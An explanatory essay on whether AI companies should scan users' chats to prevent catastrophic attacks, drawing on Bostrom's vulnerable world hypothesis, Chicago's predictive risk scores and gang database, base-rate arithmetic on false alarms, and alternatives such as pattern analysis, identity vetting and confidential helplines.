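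He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

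If a black ball is easy to use, the usual safeguards fail. Censorship works only until someone else rediscovers the secret. Controls on materials don't work if the materials are everywhere. Punishment deters most people, but not the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. The authorities would have to catch them while they were still preparing, and since nobody knows who they are, that means watching everyone.

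In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck, with AI passing anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. The system might have to be in place before the danger appears, because there could be only hours or days of warning.

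Bostrom also considered changing people's motives, which is what most violence prevention tries to do. He thought it could be a useful supplement but would offer only very partial protection. On his assumptions he is right, because a programme that halved the number of people willing to destroy a city would still leave more than 4,000.

Those assumptions don't describe AI misuse so far. The hackers in the known cases mostly stole data or money, and a would-be biological attacker still needs a laboratory and practice using it. Bostrom called his hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He did not say whether such surveillance would be desirable overall.

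### Defences, despots and new enemies

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that other technologies can usually counter dangerous inventions. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could blunt a biological attack without anyone watching laboratories, and faster progress would bring them sooner. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on defence, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. How far defence can replace surveillance probably depends on the type of defence. A new vaccine takes months to reach people, while masks and air filters can work against a pathogen not yet identified.

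The essay's other objection is that a surveillance state may be more dangerous than the people it watches. States have carried out many of the worst killings in history. A world surveillance state would have reason to crush dissent and to develop the weapons it was meant to prevent, so that nobody could overthrow it. Bostrom concedes part of this, and describes a system built in advance and left on standby as "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests limiting the danger through "structured transparency", under which several independent parties must approve any use of the system and each official sees only what a decision requires. He leaves open how likely this is to work.

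Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating risks, which are only possibilities, as if they were direct and looming threats. There are always more possibilities to guard against, so emergency measures could spread without any natural end, and a "global security elite" could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. The danger may still be real, but anyone proposing such powers should say who would decide when to end them.

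Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* gives the reply closest to violence prevention. He points out that membership of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want destruction, can change. Repression radicalises some of its victims, so harsh surveillance could create some of the attackers it was looking for. He would rather map dangerous technologies in advance and reduce the number of people who want destruction. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in the novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose persecution in the Cultural Revolution turns her against humanity. Because her case is fictional, it can illustrate how this could happen but is not evidence of how often it does.

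### What each method has to know

The methods in use today need far less information than Bostrom's system, but they differ in where that information ends up.

| Method | What someone must know | Who holds it | Who else could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence interruption | Who is quarrelling with whom this week | The worker, mostly in memory | Few people, since little is on paper |
| Focused deterrence | Who belongs to which group, and what legal leverage exists | Police and their partners | Prosecutors and other agencies |
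| Norm campaigns and adverts | Nothing about named people, or only a search term | Nobody, or a search company | Few people |
| Bystander reports | What one person saw or heard | A friend, relative or teacher | Police or a prevention programme, once the person reports it |
| Scan of every chat | The content of all users' conversations | The AI company | Governments with legal authority, or anyone the company chooses to tell in an emergency |

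A bystander's report requires no new data collection, because the bystander already has the information. A mother who finds a knife, for example, decides whom to tell. She may be mistaken or malicious, but her report exposes one person rather than a whole population. Violence interrupters keep so few records that a prosecutor would have little to demand.

A chatbot company keeps much more. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, notes that people tell chatbots about medical symptoms, legal strategies and moments of crisis, but these conversations have no protection like professional secrecy. Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, explains that the Stored Communications Act generally stops American providers from giving customers' messages to the government except in emergencies. The digital-rights group EFF argues that police otherwise need a warrant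 to get chat logs.

Governments have made few demands for AI users' data so far. OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, lists 146 requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other account information and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. But a future government could ask for much more, because the records already exist.

### Chicago's risk scores

Police may use a list made for prevention to find suspects. In 2013, Chicago's police department tested a Strategic Subjects List of the 426 people it thought most likely to be involved in gun violence, and referred them to local commanders for help or warnings. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were just as likely to be shot or killed, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers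 suspected that some officers had used the list as a source of leads after shootings.

Hollywood blamed poor implementation more than the idea of prediction, according to Fortune (2016). The BBC's *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago* reports that the police said the list's predictions had since improved. Both points may be fair. The later model by Heller and colleagues predicted shootings quite well, but a good prediction only protects people if someone acts on it usefully.

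The scoring then expanded to many more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The department scored everyone its officers had arrested in a four-year period, including those arrested for minor non-violent offences. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score.

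Many people who used the scores did not understand them. About 16 percent of those with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the figure at around 95 percent. The scores went nearly two and a half years without an update. All sworn staff could see them, and officers copied them into arrest reports. Senior staff wrongly told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. The sheriff's office had a data-sharing agreement, and prosecutors sometimes received scores.

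The scores could also hurt people directly. Police used them to help decide who received a "custom notification", a visit that offered services much as focused deterrence does. Anyone who received one could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even if they had no prior convictions. According to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, police also used the scores to choose people for targeted arrests. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

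### Gang databases

Focused deterrence requires police to know who belongs to which gang, and Chicago's gang records show how badly police can handle that information. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's "Gang Database"* (2021) reports that officers had labelled 134,242 people as gang members during arrests, 95 percent of them Black or Latino. The police did not tell people about the label, gave them no way to appeal, and had no process for removing old or mistaken entries. In 2019, the office had found that the department shared its gang information with more than 500 outside agencies, including immigration authorities, without agreements on how they could use it.

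ProPublica reports that Eddie Johnson, then the police superintendent, called gang intelligence a vital part of preventing violence. He promised reforms, but two years later the department had made little progress on a replacement system. It had also drafted a rule that would let officers add people without arresting them, but left an older, stricter draft on its website for eight months.

Some gang intelligence is useful, as Johnson said, but focused deterrence doesn't need this much. Boston's original programme focused on only about 1,300 people. A short list is easier to keep accurate, and the people managing it can remove anyone who has left a gang.

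An AI company's list of suspicious users would face the same pressures. Police would want it to investigate other crimes, and other companies would want it to screen customers. A person who asked one strange question about toxins might be turned away by several services and never learn why.

### Is scanning every chat mass surveillance?

Software that searches everyone's chats is mass surveillance by the standard in the 2014 United Nations report. Software that searched only for keywords would miss most of what people meant. In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which is now automatic, from spying on conversations, which has needed a person to listen and interpret. AI can do that work, so a shortage of listeners no longer protects people from spying.

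Europe has had a similar argument over "Chat Control", a proposal to make messaging services detect child sexual abuse material. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) reports that digital-rights groups and members of the European Parliament called the proposal mass surveillance. In December 2025 the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, dropped the explicit requirement to scan and made the measures formally voluntary. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, compares chatbots with email in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, saying people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them.

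There is also a reasonable case for scanning chats. A chatbot has to process a user's words to answer them, whereas an email provider carries them to somebody else. The company is checking how people use its own product, much as a chemical supplier checks its orders. It can't arrest anyone, its staff see a small share of the chats, and a user who objects can go elsewhere. Supporters of regulation can add that companies already scan chats, so the remaining question is what they should do with the results. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Owen and Hayes's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urged Canada to bring consumer chatbots under its online-harms legislation immediately.

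These arguments show that a company's scan can be less dangerous than a government's, but not that it is targeted. The danger depends heavily on how the company uses the result. Software that blocks a request for a nerve agent recipe and keeps no record only denies the user an answer. But if the software opens a file that staff read and police can obtain, the scan does much of what people fear from state surveillance.

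A legal duty to report would make a company's scanning more like a government's. Michael Geist (2026) warns on his blog that holding companies liable for what they fail to report would encourage them to watch users more closely. Van Dort favours mandatory reporting but would model it on American child-protection law, which requires companies to report abuse material they know about without making them search for it. That approach could tempt companies to look less carefully, since they can't be punished for failing to report what they never found.

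### A million false alarms

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait someone is looking for. The base rate of people who plan serious attacks is so low that even an excellent detector will flag mostly harmless people.

Imagine a chatbot with a billion users, of whom 100 are planning serious harm. Its detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Trained staff then read the flagged chats and keep 90 percent of the true cases and 0.1 percent of the false ones. These figures are invented, and the error rates are optimistic.

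| Stage | Planning serious harm | Harmless | Chance that a person at this stage is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| After the automated scan | 90 | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| After human review | 81 | About 1,000 | 1 in 13 |

Investigators narrow a billion users to about 1,081, including 81 of the 100 who are dangerous. If each of those 81 would otherwise have killed several people, many voters would probably accept 1,000 mistaken police visits to stop them.

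But software would have inspected a billion people's chats, and staff would have read those of a million harmless users. At ten minutes per user, the reading would take about 100 reviewers a year. Novelists, security researchers, biologists and people in distress would be overrepresented among those users, and the software would flag some of them repeatedly.

The result also depends heavily on the reviewers. If they wrongly passed on 1 percent of the false cases instead of 0.1 percent, they would refer 10,000 harmless people, and only about one referral in 125 would be right. They could easily make that many mistakes, because they see the same words that misled the software. A detector also usually checks conversations rather than people. If each user had 500 conversations a year and errors were independent, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one conversation in 500,000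 to keep the share of harmless users flagged each year to 0.1 percent.

Detection is much more accurate for common offences. With 10,000 dangerous users instead of 100, the same process would find 8,100 of them and still refer about 1,000 harmless people, so nearly nine in ten referrals would be correct. This makes scanning easier to justify for ordinary hacking than for biological attacks, although biological attacks are the reason usually given for it.

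A tip from someone who knows the user is a much better starting point than screening every user. A brother who reports a threat has picked out one person for a specific reason, and he can say whether that person owns a gun or writes crime fiction.

### Do people stop talking?

Surveillance can also discourage people from saying or reading things that are legal. The best-known evidence comes from Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in June 2013, and that their longer-term trend changed too. Some of the immediate fall could instead reflect fading interest in terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier.

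Evidence that Britain's Prevent programme chills speech is mixed. Busher, Choudhury and colleagues interviewed and surveyed school and college staff for *What the Prevent Duty Means for Schools and Colleges in England* (2017). They found relatively little support for the idea that the legal duty to report concerns had shut down classroom discussion, though many staff worried that it made Muslim students feel stigmatised. Teachers may not notice self-censorship, however, because pupils who decide to keep quiet are unlikely to tell them. The interviews by Thomas, Grossman and colleagues suggested that Prevent may also keep worried friends and relatives from speaking up.

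Scanning chatbot conversations would be less effective if dangerous users stopped confiding in chatbots. If publicity about arrests led half of the 100 dangerous users to switch to an open-weight model, the scan and review would find about 40 people instead of 81. The number of harmless people referred would stay at about 1,000, because they would have no reason to leave. People who used a chatbot to talk themselves out of violence might also stop, and nobody would notice.

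### Looking at patterns instead of people

A company can learn how people misuse its model without staff reading individual chats. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and shows analysts a description of each remaining group. Anthropic used it to spot a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation.

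This protects users from curious employees, but software still processes their chats. The rule that discards small groups also hides anyone acting alone, so Clio could not find the 100 attackers in the example. But it could reveal that thousands of users had started asking about a new hacking tool. The company could then warn anyone who asked about it, or tell the police that an advert might be worthwhile, without naming anybody.

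### Checking identity only where it matters

Bostrom's partial measures include stricter customer checks in biotechnology, where suppliers of synthetic DNA already check their customers. An AI company could do the same for its most dangerous capabilities. Anyone could use the ordinary model anonymously, but people who wanted help with advanced hacking or sensitive biology would have to prove who they were and why they needed it.

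This would reduce the number of people who need monitoring. Suppose 100,000 people passed the checks, including 10 of the 100 attackers. The same detector, applied only to them, would flag 9 of the 10 attackers and about 100 innocent people. Even before human review, one flag in 12 would be correct, compared with one in 11,000 when scanning everyone. The other 90 attackers would have to use a weaker model.

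Vetting would not stop everyone who is dangerous. A trusted scientist who intended harm would pass, as Bruce Ivins probably would have. The French-speaking activist whom Anthropic investigated used stolen access keys, and verified accounts could be stolen too. Vetting also doesn't affect someone who runs a capable open-weight model at home. Honest people without an employer to vouch for them, such as amateur biologists and independent security researchers, could lose access to useful tools. And unless the ordinary model reliably refuses dangerous requests, people have no reason to apply for vetted access.

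### Somewhere to call that isn't the police

A confidential helpline needs only the information callers choose to give. It could advise a mother who is afraid of her son but more afraid of having him arrested, or a student whose friend has started boasting about break-ins. Because friends and family make so few Prevent referrals, many people might use such a service. The helpline would have to tell callers plainly when it would break confidence, such as when a caller described an imminent attack. This would deter some callers, but if the helpline had a secret arrangement with the police, a caller who discovered it would warn others.

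Van Dort proposes a different independent body, a tipline where companies would report serious threats and outside experts would decide whether to tell the police. Experts with no product to protect might judge cases more consistently than a company's own staff. But the tipline would collect troubling chats from many companies in one place, so it would need tighter rules on access than Chicago applied to its risk scores.

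### Limits on referral

The inspector general's advice to Chicago applies quite directly to AI companies. A company should write down what a flag is for, let staff see it only when their work requires it, and record everyone outside the company who receives it. It should also treat a flag as only a suspicion, just as the police should have distinguished arrests from convictions. Bostrom's idea of shared approval could work on a small scale, with someone outside the company approving each non-urgent referral.

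It is harder to decide how long to keep dismissed flags. Deleting them would help avoid what happened in Chicago, where old and mistaken entries followed people for years, but it could also repeat the failure in Southport, where officers did not connect repeated warnings about the same boy. One compromise would be to seal a dismissed flag for a year or two, let reviewers open it only if the same user triggered another, and delete it if the user triggered no others in that time. A patient attacker could outwait that limit, as Ali Harbi Ali would have done, since he committed murder seven years after his referral. But keeping every dismissed flag for seven years would mean holding files on millions of people who had done nothing wrong.
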